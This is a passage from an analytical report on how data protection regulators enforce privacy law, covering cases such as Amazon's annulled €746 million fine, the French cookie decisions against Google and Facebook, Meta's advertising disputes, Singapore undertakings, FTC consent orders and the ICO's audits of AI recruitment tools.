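In July 2021 Luxembourg's DPA, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest GDPR fine, for using customers' data for targeted advertising without a valid legal ground. A tribunal upheld the fine in March 2025, but a year later the country's Administrative Court annulled it and sent the case back to the CNPD. The court still agreed with most of the CNPD's findings that Amazon had broken the law.

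PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) explains that the court ruled as it did because the CNPD had not asked whether Amazon was at fault. Two judgments of the EU's top court in December 2023 had established that a DPA may fine a firm only for an intentional or negligent breach. A firm is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it actually knew. The CNPD had accepted that Amazon acted in good faith, but it treated this only as a reason to lower the fine.

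The CNPD had also not considered whether a measure other than a fine would be enough. Under a 2024 judgment, a DPA does not have to fine every breach, and it must choose a measure that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. The CNPD's lawyers had described fines as "the rule". In its final decision, the CNPD had also added a charge about customers' right to object, without giving Amazon a chance to answer it.

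Although the 2023 judgments came more than two years after the fine, they applied to it because the EU top court's interpretation of a law counts from the day the law took effect. Six of the ten largest Irish fines, worth €2.83 billion together, also predate December 2023. They may have the same weakness, depending on how carefully the Irish DPA examined fault at the time.

French judges went less far in a separate Amazon case. In December 2025 they reduced a €32 million fine on the company's French warehouse business to €15 million, after examining whether the company had been negligent and whether the fine was necessary. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), DPAs have lost appeals in most of the countries surveyed.

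Small DPAs are especially exposed to a single adverse court ruling. The law firm DLA Piper put the total of Luxembourg's GDPR fines at €746.56 million in January 2026, of which all but about €560,000 was the Amazon fine. In 2025 the CNPD issued six fines of between €1,277 and €175,000, according to *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026), by the law firm CMS. When the Administrative Court annulled the Amazon fine, it removed 99.9% of the total value of the country's fines.

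But the regulator can improve its chance of winning. Each mistake in the Amazon case was a missing step in the CNPD's reasoning or procedure. Writing a few pages on fault and on the alternatives to a fine takes little time compared with years of investigation. The same requirements apply to small fines, but negligence is usually easier to show when a firm has ignored a customer's request.

### Spain: 1,048 published fines

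Spain's DPA has taken the opposite approach. It had published 1,048 fines by 1 March 2026, according to *Numbers and Figures* (2026), part of CMS's yearly report on GDPR fines. That is 39% of the 2,685 fines with full details in CMS's database, and more than the next three countries, Italy, Romania and Poland, combined. The average Spanish fine is much lower than in most other countries.

The ten largest fines in the database make up 69% of the €6.11 billion total, and Ireland imposed nine of them. All nine were under appeal in April, so almost two thirds of the value of Europe's recorded GDPR fines depended on the outcome of those appeals.

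Spain's lead is partly due to some countries publishing fines of a few hundred euros while others publish only large ones. CMS's database is also incomplete: it gained 116 Spanish fines in the latest year, whereas Spain issued 378 in 2022. The figures are therefore better evidence of Spain's general approach than of exactly how much more it fines than its neighbours.

Many of these fines change little beyond the case itself. Spain's DPA is particularly active against private individuals and associations, mostly over unlawful video cameras, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026). A fine for a camera that films a neighbour's garden may solve the neighbour's problem, but it does little to protect anyone from a company that holds data on millions of people.

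Spain reduces a fine if the firm pays early or admits the breach. Suppose the local firm from the worked example faces its €40,000 fine and an appeal would cost €10,000 in legal fees. Without a discount, paying is cheaper than appealing only if the fine has more than a 75% chance of surviving the appeal. With a 30% discount, the firm can pay €28,000 at once, which is cheaper if that chance is above 45%. The discount therefore spares the DPA many appeals, including some in which its case is not especially strong.

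A discount will lead some firms with a good defence to pay because that is cheaper than contesting the fine, leaving the courts fewer chances to clarify the law. It also makes small fines even smaller.

The same 30% discount would not help much with the global platform. If the platform appeals, it faces a 60% chance of paying €100 million in ten years, which is equivalent to paying €27.8 million today. With the discount, it would pay €70 million now. The DPA would have to reduce the fine by roughly 70% to make immediate payment cheaper than appealing. Making firms deposit the money or pay interest during an appeal would do more, but a DPA usually needs legislation for that.

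### More than 80 fines on one company

One Spanish telecoms operator has received more than 80 fines in Spain, about ten a year since the GDPR took effect. Including fines from other DPAs, it has received more than 100.

The fines do not seem to deter this firm, and the 80th evidently deterred it no more than the first. If each were €40,000, as in the worked example, ten a year would cost it €400,000, which a large operator could treat as a normal business expense. Fixing its procedures might cost more.

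But the number of fines alone does not prove this. An operator with millions of customers will make some mistakes even with good procedures, and each fine may concern one customer's complaint. Without knowing how many breaches the operator committed each year, nobody can tell whether its conduct got better or worse. Its fines may also reflect frequent complaints by telecoms customers.

On either reading, the DPA would probably gain more from changing its method than from issuing more fines of the same kind. The next step up the enforcement pyramid could be to audit the process that keeps producing complaints, then issue a binding order to change it. This would take more days on one case but might leave the DPA with fewer complaints to handle afterwards.

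Repeated fines in Ireland are weaker evidence about deterrence. The DPA has fined Meta and its subsidiaries nine times, but it seems to have opened nearly all of those cases before the first fine in August 2021, judging by the inquiry numbers in the Irish table. So most of the later fines were for conduct that the first fine could not have prevented.

### A lighter procedure for small cases

A DPA can issue both large and small fines. France, for example, has a simplified procedure for small fines and a full procedure for large ones. Its total fines are the second highest in DLA Piper's survey, at €1.1 billion, although that figure includes some fines under rules on cookies and electronic communications.

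Separate procedures make sense because large and small cases need different amounts of care. A case that will reach the highest courts needs a long technical file, a full hearing and detailed reasoning on fault. If a DPA used this process for every ignored access request, each small fine would take far more staff time than it justified. In the earlier example, cutting the time for a small fine from 25 days to ten would allow 80 a year instead of 32.

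A fast procedure is less useful if the DPA chooses its cases badly. A simplified procedure suits breaches that are easy to prove from documents, but these are not always the most harmful. A DPA that judges itself by its number of fines will be tempted to use the procedure mostly for easy cases.

### Clearview AI: fining a firm out of reach

Clearview AI, an American company, sells access to a facial recognition database. By June 2025, regulators in the UK and the rest of Europe had fined it a total of more than €90 million, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Dutch DPA issued the latest fine in September 2024. Clearview has no office or assets within these regulators' reach.

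The deterrence formula treats every fine that survives an appeal as paid. For Clearview, it should also include the chance that the regulator can collect. If that chance is close to zero, so is the expected fine, however large the fine imposed. Courts generally do not enforce another country's public penalties, so a European DPA cannot expect an American court to collect its fine.

In Britain, a tribunal overturned the fine on Clearview on the ground that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner's Office appealed, and the Upper Tribunal heard the appeal in June 2025. A fine on a foreign firm can therefore fail in the courts of the regulator's own country, or later at collection.

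The Clearview case also took a lot of the DPAs' combined resources. Because Clearview had no main establishment in the EU, it had no lead authority, and each DPA that wanted to act had to bring its own case over the same database.

CMS considers that GDPR enforcement against companies outside the EU now works effectively. That may be true of firms that depend on European customers, because they could lose that business even if their bank accounts are elsewhere. The Italian DPA, for instance, suspended access to ChatGPT before it fined OpenAI €15 million. Against a firm like Clearview, a DPA can probably do more by acting against any European organisations that use the product.

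### Do fines change what firms do?

noyb, the campaign group, asked data protection professionals which enforcement measures would make companies comply. When a DPA decision against their own company included a fine, 67.4% said it would influence decision makers to comply more. For fines on other organisations the figure was 61.5%.

The gap between these figures is small. If managers respond almost as much to other firms' fines as to their own, each published fine influences far more firms than the one that pays it. A DPA with few staff should then ensure that the right firms hear about its cases, for example through trade associations.

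The survey is weak evidence for this, though. It measured what professionals expect, not whether their companies then behaved differently. The professionals also benefit when their managers take data protection seriously, and a fine strengthens their case for a bigger budget. noyb campaigns for more fines and presents the results under the heading "more fines = more compliance", which a survey of opinions cannot establish. The two questions do not distinguish large fines from small ones, or fines that firms paid from fines still under appeal.

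Comparing fined firms with similar unfined firms, before and after the fine, would give better evidence, but the way DPAs choose targets makes this difficult. They tend to fine firms that have just had a data breach or a wave of complaints, and such firms often improve their security anyway. Researchers who looked only at the fined firms would credit the fine with all of the improvement.

### Do large fines work even when nobody pays them?

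Supporters of large fines can reply that fines should not be judged by how much is collected. A large case settles what the law means for a whole industry, and a fine of hundreds of millions gets a board's attention long before the company pays it. On this view, Ireland's €4 billion in fines has been effective even though the companies have not yet paid most of it.

The Amazon case gives this argument some support. Amazon had not paid the fine, and a court had suspended the CNPD's corrective measures in December 2021. Yet by the hearing in January 2026, both sides agreed that the company now complied. It had begun asking customers for consent before using their data for targeted advertising. The CNPD (2026) said its action had brought Amazon's practices into full compliance.

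It is much harder to show that the fine caused the change. The CNPD has an interest in taking credit for it. Amazon had adjusted some practices before the CNPD's decision, so the investigation itself seems to have had some effect. Google, too, had changed several practices before its Irish fine. Other regulators and courts were also questioning the same legal ground for advertising during those years, and Amazon may have changed because it expected one of them to rule against it. Amazon also took more than four years after the fine to complete the change, and it went on earning advertising revenue during that time.

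Large fines have set precedents that both help and hinder enforcement. The Luxembourg court confirmed that Amazon could not rely on its own business interests as a legal ground for this kind of advertising, and the Irish High Court upheld the findings against TikTok. Other DPAs can use both judgments in their own cases. But DPAs must now prove fault, and firms can challenge the European Data Protection Board's decisions directly in the EU courts. Meta has gone further and challenged whether the Irish constitution allows a body that is not a court to impose such large penalties (The Irish Times, *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules*, 2025). If Meta wins, the Irish DPA could lose its main sanction against every firm.

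The useful precedents came from the findings of breach, which would have been just as valid without a fine. A DPA could therefore issue only a finding and a corrective order. It would not need to justify the size of a fine, and the firm would have less money at stake in an appeal. But a firm may fight just as hard against an order that threatens a profitable practice. TikTok's appeal delayed the suspension of its data transfers as well as the fine.

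## Concentrating on dominant firms

The main argument for concentrating on dominant firms is the number of people one case can reach. When France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reviewed a fine on Google in January 2022, the company had about 47 million users in France and more than 90% of the search market, according to the court's *Cookies publicitaires* (2022). One change to Google's home page reaches more people than any realistic number of cases against local firms.

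Smaller firms may also copy the leaders. Few can afford a legal opinion on a vaguely worded duty, and a well-known website is a free example to follow. Direct evidence of such copying is scarce, though.

Large firms also have less excuse for breaking the rules. When France's DPA, the CNIL, began enforcing new rules on cookies in 2021, it ordered most offending websites to comply. But it started sanction proceedings at once against the largest companies, because it reasoned that they could not have missed the new rules and had the means to follow them. Fines on Google, Facebook and Amazon made up €345 million of the €421 million in cookie fines that the CNIL imposed from 2020 to 2022, according to its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023).

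A firm's size can be a poor guide to the harm it does. Clearview AI was a small company when it collected photographs of people across the world. Large firms can also tie up a regulator's small team for years with appeals.

### The French cookie decisions of December 2021

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Advertisers use cookies to recognise the same person on different sites, and EU law requires the person's consent for this.

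Google and Facebook have their main EU establishments in Ireland, so the GDPR's one-stop shop would have sent a French case against them to the Irish DPA. But the consent rule for cookies comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which each country writes into its own law and enforces itself. The CNIL used the French version to fine Google €100 million in December 2020. Google appealed, and in January 2022 the Conseil d'État upheld the fine and ruled that the one-stop shop does not cover these rules, even when a company handles the data across borders. The appeal ended within 14 months of the fine, whereas WhatsApp has been contesting its first Irish fine since 2021.

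The breach was also easy to prove. CNIL inspectors opened Google's French site in March 2020 and found that it immediately installed seven cookies, four of them purely for advertising.

The CNIL's next cases, decided on 31 December 2021, concerned the design of consent banners. Visitors to facebook.com, google.fr and youtube.com could accept cookies in the first window but had to open a second to refuse them. According to JURIST's *France watchdog fines Google, Facebook €210M for cookie usage* (2022), the CNIL cited research in which 93% of users never went past the first window. A company that puts the refusal button in the second window can therefore expect very few refusals.

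The CNIL fined Facebook €60 million and Google €150 million, with €90 million of Google's fine falling on its American company and €60 million on its Irish one. It also ordered both firms to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them within three months, or pay €100,000 for each day of delay (DLA Piper, 2022).

In April 2022, Google began to introduce a new first screen for cookie consent, with equal "Reject all" and "Accept all" buttons. It started with YouTube in France and promised the same for Search and for the rest of the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. In a post on Google's blog, *New cookie choices in Europe*, Adhya (2022) attributed the redesign to talks with several regulators and to "specific direction" from the CNIL. Facebook added an "only allow essential cookies" button, and the CNIL closed its case in July 2022, according to Arab News' *France closes 'cookies'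 case against Facebook* (2022).

The link between enforcement and conduct is clearer here than in Luxembourg's Amazon case. The order specified the change, Google made it at about the time the deadline expired, and the company cited the regulator as a reason. But DPAs in five other countries had updated their guidance during the previous year, so the CNIL may have affected the timing more than the result. It is also unclear how many people used the new buttons. In June 2022, 39% of French internet users in a CNIL survey refused cookies, but that figure reflects the whole French campaign.

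The daily penalty probably had little effect. French law caps it at €100,000, according to the CNIL's *Délibération de la formation restreinte no SAN-2025-004 du 1er septembre 2025* (2025), the full text of a later decision against Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, according to the same text, or about €100,000 every ten seconds. (The AI Office's maximum daily penalty, 5% of daily turnover, would be about $48 million for a company of that size.) A further fine was a more serious threat. The CNIL had fined Google twice in 13 months, and the Conseil d'État upheld the first of those fines four weeks after the second. Adding a button was also cheap compared with giving up a line of business.

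### Did the change last?

The CNIL fined Google over cookies for a third time in September 2025. The fine, €325 million, was larger than the previous two and also covered advertising in Gmail. The case began three years earlier with a complaint from noyb about advertisements that looked like emails in Gmail inboxes. Inspectors also examined the process for creating a Google account. Until October 2023, a new user could accept cookies for personalised advertising with two clicks but needed six to refuse them.

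The CNIL had already told the same two Google companies, in its December 2021 decision, that both choices must take equal effort. Google applied this to signed-out visitors to Search and YouTube in April 2022, but to people creating an account only 18 months later, when inspectors had been looking at its services for a year. The 2025 case, which did not concern the banner that the CNIL had ordered Google to change, suggests that Google obeyed the order where it applied but was slow to extend the principle to its other services.

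The October 2023 change also left a second problem. New users could refuse personalised advertising easily, but still could not open an account without accepting some advertising cookies, and Google still did not tell them so clearly. Making access to a service conditional on accepting cookies is known as a "cookie wall". The CNIL does not consider cookie walls unlawful in themselves, but it requires companies to explain the choice, and suggested wording that Google could have used. Cookie walls are becoming more common, according to the CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025).

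The scale of the Google case again supports concentrating on a dominant firm. The cookie breach affected more than 74 million accounts, and 53 million people had seen the Gmail advertisements, according to the CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025). The CNIL's earlier fines against Google also helped it to prove fault, which the EU's top court has required since December 2023. The CNIL called Google negligent because it had already fined the company over cookies in 2020 and 2021.

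Google argued once more that the Irish DPA should lead, because creating an account involves processing data across borders. The CNIL replied that the account page led to several separate uses of data, and that it was punishing only those covered by the ePrivacy rules. It accepted that it had no power to punish Google for cross-border breaches of the GDPR. The French route therefore works for cookies and email marketing, but a DPA cannot use it for most of what a large platform does with personal data.

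*Google seeks to overturn record French €325M privacy fine* (Newman, 2026) reported in January that Google had appealed to the Conseil d'État. The court has since sided with the CNIL in two related cases. In July it approved a model cookie banner that the CNIL had proposed (Musset, 2026, *Vie privée sur Internet*), and in October it upheld a €50 million fine on the telecoms company Orange (Musset, 2026, *Publicités et cookies*). The CNIL had fined Orange partly for the same kind of advertisement between emails, which makes a complete victory for Google less likely.

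### Meta's four answers to one complaint

The dispute over personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram went through the lead authority and took much longer. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. It can ask for consent, show that it needs the data to perform a contract with the person, or show that it has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override.

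On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram forced their users to agree to personalised advertising. Meta replied that people who accepted its updated terms had entered a contract for a service that included personalised advertising, so it was not relying on consent. The Irish DPA provisionally accepted this legal basis and proposed to fine Meta only for explaining it badly. Other DPAs objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish DPA.

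The Irish DPA then fined Meta €390 million and gave it three months to comply. Meta appealed, as it has with all but one of its Irish fines, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*. At the end of the three months, Meta announced that it would now rely on legitimate interest, and it let users object through a form.

This second position lasted about seven months. In a case that began with Germany's competition authority, the EU's top court ruled that Meta's interest in selling personalised advertising could not justify such extensive use of data without consent. Norway's DPA, which applies the GDPR although Norway is outside the EU, then banned the practice there, with a penalty of one million kroner a day. The Board extended the ban to the European Economic Area.

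Meta switched to consent, but people who refused had to pay €9.99 a month on the web for a version without advertising, an arrangement critics called "pay or consent". The Board concluded in an April 2024 opinion that large platforms would rarely obtain valid consent by offering only those two options. That November Meta lowered the price and added a free version with less personalised advertising. The European Commission later used the Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest platforms, to fine Meta for the original offer. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users a new choice between full and limited personalisation from January 2026.

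| Meta's justification | In use from | Main action against it | Time since the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | May 2018 | Irish fines of €390 million and an order to comply, December 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Legitimate interest | April 2023 | Ban across the European Economic Area, October 2023 | 5 years 5 months |
| Consent or payment | November 2023 | Commission fine of €200 million, April 2025 | 6 years 11 months |
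| Consent, payment or less personalised advertising | November 2024 | Agreement with the Commission on a new choice, December 2025 | 7 years 6 months |

Meta could obey each order without stopping personalised advertising. The 2022 decisions ruled out one legal argument, and Meta replaced it with another within the deadline. The regulators then had to examine the new argument from the beginning. The French order required a result that anyone with a browser could check, so Google and Facebook could not satisfy it by changing their legal reasoning.

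The Meta complaint also threatened the way the company earns most of its money, whereas a refusal button costs a platform only part of its advertising income from the people who click on it. Websites' advertising prices fall by about half when advertisers cannot use cookies to recognise people, according to earlier research cited in *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022). The €390 million fine was equivalent to about €85 million for each year that Meta relied on the contract argument before the decision, which is less than 0.1% of its 2022 revenue. Even if Meta had paid at once, it would have had good reason to continue the practice for as long as possible.

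As a result of the years of work, people in the EU can now use Facebook and Instagram free of charge with less personalised advertising, which they could not do in 2018. The top court's ruling also binds every other company, including those that a small DPA would never have the resources to fight. But a DPA that takes on a dominant firm's main source of income should expect several rounds of enforcement, and its first order should state what users must be able to do.

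### Google's share of a smaller market

Data protection law can strengthen dominant firms. Johnson and colleagues studied the technology vendors that websites use, such as companies that place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. Their sample was the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide, or more than 27,000 sites after removing duplicates. A program opened each home page 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded every outside company the page contacted.

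One week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of the drop came within a few days of the law's start date. By the end of the year the average had returned to its old level, although sites still used 6% fewer advertising vendors than before.

Sites dropped Google and Facebook less than other vendors. Google's share of links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9% in the first week, and Facebook's rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time. The usual measure of market concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, rose by 17%. Without Google and Facebook, it would have fallen by 6%.

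Google lost customers, but its competitors lost more. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably handled personal data and by 6% among the others. The overall increase had also faded by December, but the market for advertising vendors was still 6% more concentrated than before the GDPR.

Whether a strict regulator makes a difference is much less clear. Johnson and colleagues rated each country's DPA using a 2008 survey of companies' views of its strictness. Sites with mostly EU visitors cut an estimated 0.18 more vendors each where the DPA had a strict reputation, a difference that was not statistically significant (standard error 0.15). Sites under strict DPAs did seem to add fewer vendors back later in the year, but the differences were modest and the survey was ten years old.

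The study has better evidence that the size of the possible fine mattered. Sites with only a few EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were nearly all from the EU. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the GDPR bases fines on worldwide turnover, so a site with few EU visitors risked a fine that was large compared with its EU revenue.

Like other research on the GDPR's effects, the study has no comparison group. The researchers therefore trust the change in the first week more than the rebound, which could partly reflect the industry's ordinary growth. They also suspect that sites became less cautious when no fines followed. European regulators fined no one in this sector over cookies until the CNIL's cases in December 2020.

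Concentrating on the leaders could offset Google's gain if websites prefer Google because they think a large vendor is legally safer. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may offer better compliance and may draw regulators' attention away from the websites themselves. A regulator that regularly took action against the largest vendors could make them look less safe. But an order might instead make a vendor look safer, because a vendor that has changed its product under a regulator's supervision is easier to recommend to a cautious client.

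Evidence from France weakly supports the second possibility. Johnson and colleagues also looked at spring 2021, when the CNIL's grace period for its new cookie rules ended. Websites again used fewer vendors and the market again became more concentrated, even though the CNIL had fined Google €100 million a few months earlier. But that fine concerned cookies on Google's own search site, not the advertising services it sells to other websites. A DPA would probably have to act against those services to reduce Google's advantage as a vendor. Even then, websites would have other reasons to choose Google, such as higher advertising income.

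### Acting on a common supplier

A regulator can reach many firms with fewer resources by finding a supplier that they all depend on. Many websites, for example, get their cookie banners from companies called consent management platforms, which also record what each visitor chooses.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) worked with the platforms that supply banners to nearly 80% of the country's 500 most popular websites. According to the ICO (2025), the platforms changed the options they offer so that the banners comply with the law by default. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, writing to each of the nearly 400 websites would take almost 400 person-days. If there were ten suppliers and each took ten person-days of meetings and checks, covering the same websites would take 100 person-days. The suppliers' new customers would also get the lawful version without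 further work by the regulator.

Suppliers of this kind have little reason to resist. They sell legal compliance, so a banner that breaks the law is a defective product, and changing a default costs them little. An advertising vendor whose income depends on collecting data would have far more to lose and would probably resist. The approach is therefore likely to work best where the supplier does not profit from the breach.

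It is hard to measure how much the suppliers contributed in Britain, because the ICO was also testing the 1,000 most popular sites and writing to those that failed. By December 2025 nearly all of the 1,000 passed, but the ICO did not report how many had improved because of a new default.

Research on an earlier change to a shared tool gives some support. In autumn 2020 the online advertising industry updated the common system that websites use to pass on visitors' choices. Johnson and colleagues found that websites used fewer vendors at about the same time. The market also became more concentrated then, so working through a common supplier does not avoid that side effect.

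A default also covers only what the supplier controls. A website may be able to change the settings, or load trackers unconnected to the banner. In 2018, most websites, including many with a consent notice, contacted outside vendors before the visitor had clicked on anything. The ICO therefore tested whether sites stored advertising cookies before visitors had chosen or after they had refused, and whether the banner made refusing as easy as accepting.

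## Negotiated compliance: undertakings, settlements and voluntary audits

The ICO improved Britain's cookie banners partly by reaching agreement with the firms that supply them. Many regulators also end individual cases by agreement, which can spare both sides years in court. But the regulator usually gives up the chance of a formal finding that the firm broke the law, and it has to rely on the firm's promise to comply.

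What that promise is worth depends on who proposes it, what exactly the firm agrees to do, who checks, and what happens if the firm breaks its word. The main forms differ on all of these points:

| Form | Who proposes it | What the firm promises | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary undertaking (Singapore) | The firm, early in the investigation | A dated plan to fix the cause | The firm declares that it has finished, and the DPA reviews this | The DPA enforces the terms or resumes its investigation |
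| Consent order (United States) | Usually the agency, after investigating | Specific bans and a compliance programme, often for 20 years | Often an outside assessor that the firm pays | A court can impose penalties |
| Amicable settlement (Ireland) | The DPA, if agreement looks likely | A remedy for the person who complained | The person who complained | That person can complain again |
| Voluntary audit (Britain) | The DPA, with the firm's consent | Actions in response to recommendations | The DPA, mainly at firms with large remaining risks | Nothing automatic, though the DPA keeps its other powers |

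### Singapore: the firm writes the plan

Singapore's DPA, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), often accepts undertakings after a data breach such as a ransomware attack. Under the PDPC's *Guide on Active Enforcement* (2022), a firm must ask for one at the start of the investigation or soon after. It must show that it already had sound data protection policies and attach a plan that gives the likely cause of the breach, the steps to fix it and a date for each step. The PDPC allows no extra time to write the plan.

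The PDPC accepts an undertaking only if it expects a result at least as good as that of a full investigation, with less effort. It will probably refuse if the firm denies responsibility, if the breach was deliberate, or if the firm has had a similar incident before. Signing is not an admission of breach, but the PDPC publishes the undertaking. If the firm doesn't carry out the promised plan, the PDPC can order it to do so or can resume the investigation, which can end in a fine of up to S$1 million or 10% of the firm's turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

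A Starbucks case shows how detailed the plans can be. In September 2022 the PDPC learned that data on about 333,000 of the chain's customers in Singapore was for sale online. The intruder had used an administrator account at the outside company that ran the customer database. Starbucks promised 15 actions, including two-factor authentication and a security check of that company, and listed the status of each. Such undertakings require the firm to send a signed declaration within 14 days of completing the plan, and a false declaration is a criminal offence. The PDPC announced in November 2023 that Starbucks had complied.

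An undertaking should take five or six months at most, compared with up to 18 months for a full investigation, according to Mondaq's *Recent Updates To The Personal Data Protection Act Investigation And Enforcement Regime*. The department store OG signed one five months after hackers sent it a ransom demand. But AEM Holdings, which makes chip-testing equipment, signed one ten months after it reported an attack.

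The PDPC published 105 undertakings between September 2020 and February 2026, according to its *Undertakings* list. It published 33 by the end of 2023, 44 in 2024 and 24 in 2025. Only one organisation, the Employment and Employability Institute, appears twice, in 2020 and 2023.

Repeat breaches may be more common than this suggests, because the PDPC is unlikely to accept another undertaking for a similar incident. A firm that had a second breach would probably appear among the PDPC's formal decisions instead, so comparing the two lists would give a better estimate.

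Most of the promised repairs are uncontroversial. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025) describes three undertakings in which firms agreed to measures such as stronger passwords, staff training and security tests. A hacked firm gains nothing from weak passwords, so it wants much the same repairs as the regulator. Singapore's record is therefore poor evidence of how undertakings would work with a firm that profits from breaking the law.

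### Facebook and the American consent order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces privacy mainly through a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Unlike European DPAs, it usually cannot fine a firm for a first breach. But it can settle with the firm through a consent order, which the firm accepts without admitting the allegations. A court can then impose penalties if the firm breaches the order, so the settlement gives the FTC a threat it lacked during negotiations.

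Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. For 20 years, Facebook had to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their privacy settings allowed. It also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years.

In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of the data was about friends of the people who took the quiz, and the quiz app had collected it while the order was in force. Facebook had learned of this in 2015, yet its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017.

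The assessments had several weaknesses. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, which relied heavily on what the company's managers told it. The assessor mainly tested whether Facebook's controls worked as the company had described them, so a serious risk that the controls did not cover could go unnoticed. The public saw the reports only with large parts blacked out.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to settle charges that it had breached the order, and it paid the following year. A firm that agrees to a penalty has no reason to appeal, whereas every Irish fine of more than €17 million was still under appeal in April 2026. But two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not require Facebook to change its business model.

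The new order was meant to fix the flaws in the assessments. The assessor must now collect its own evidence instead of relying mainly on managers' statements, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify that the company complies. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and it proposed stricter terms. The redesigned assessment evidently detected more than the old one, and it showed that the programme still had problems more than a decade after the company's first promise.

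In December 2023 the FTC reached a consent order with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. It alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of shops. The system often flagged the wrong people, and staff followed some customers or accused them in front of others. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. Rite Aid was bankrupt at the time and closed its last shops in 2025, so the order was never fully tested.

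A firm can also try to end an order early, and a 20-year order has to stay in force through several changes of leadership at the regulator. Twitter, now called X, paid $150 million in 2022 for breaching an earlier order and accepted a new one. In 2026 X asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order, arguing that it blocked the company's work on AI. The agency opened the request to public comment on 3 June, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026).

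### Amicable settlement in Ireland

When the Irish DPA thinks that a firm and a complainant can agree, it can try to arrange a settlement. If they settle, Irish law treats the complaint as withdrawn, and the DPA makes no finding about whether the firm broke the law.

The Irish DPA resolved 163 of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded in 2025 (78%) amicably, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). These complaints often concern large platforms, because Ireland is their lead authority. Someone who wants a copy of their data or an old account deleted may care much more about a quick result than a formal decision.

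Critics such as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, object that a settlement helps the person who complained but leaves the underlying practice unchanged. Suppose a platform wrongly ignores deletion requests from 1,000 people and ten of them complain. If the DPA settles all ten complaints, it can report a 100% success rate, but the other 990 people still have no remedy.

Settlements also leave the DPA with less evidence for later cases. The CNIL could call Google negligent in 2025 because it had already fined the company twice over cookies. A firm that has settled a hundred complaints has no finding against it. The DPA can reduce this problem by recording the cause of each complaint and opening its own inquiry when the same cause recurs, but understaffed DPAs tend to cut such inquiries first.

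### Britain's audits of AI recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited several companies that develop or provide AI tools for recruitment. The companies took part voluntarily. Their tools searched for possible candidates, scored CVs or assessed interviews. The audits excluded tools that used generative AI or biometric data. The auditors read policies and technical documents and interviewed staff.

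The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some of the audited tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain legally protected characteristics. Others guessed people's gender or ethnicity, often from their names, and some providers used these guesses to test their tools for bias. Several providers planned to keep large databases of candidates indefinitely. One published a one-year limit but restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so in practice it kept most profiles indefinitely.

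The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. They also gave the audits high marks, including 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of the main privacy risks in their tools.

It is less clear how many of the recommendations the companies carried out. The ICO (2024) said in its press release that it had followed up with the organisations and confirmed that they had implemented its recommended actions. The audit report says only that the ICO followed up with "certain organisations" that had significant outstanding risks, and that these had "undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations. One of the audited companies was still "actively working" on them when the report came out. The high acceptance rate therefore mostly measures what companies said they would do.

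The results may also be too favourable because the audits were voluntary, and a provider that knows its tool breaks the law has good reason to decline. The ICO still learned a lot about an industry that most job applicants never see, and it published examples that other providers could use to check their own tools.

The ICO later turned to the employers that use such tools. More than 30 spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The resulting report, *Recruitment rewired* (2026), found that many were probably letting software make decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement, and lacked the safeguards that the law then requires. Many did not accept that they were letting software make these decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The law firm sees the ICO's message as a strong signal that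 enforcement may follow.

These findings suggest that working through suppliers has the same limit here as with cookie banners. A provider can remove an unlawful filter for all its customers, but each employer decides whether a person reads the applications that the software rejects. Because the second exercise concerned employers, the findings do not show whether the companies audited in 2024 kept their promises.

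### X and Grok: from the High Court to an undertaking

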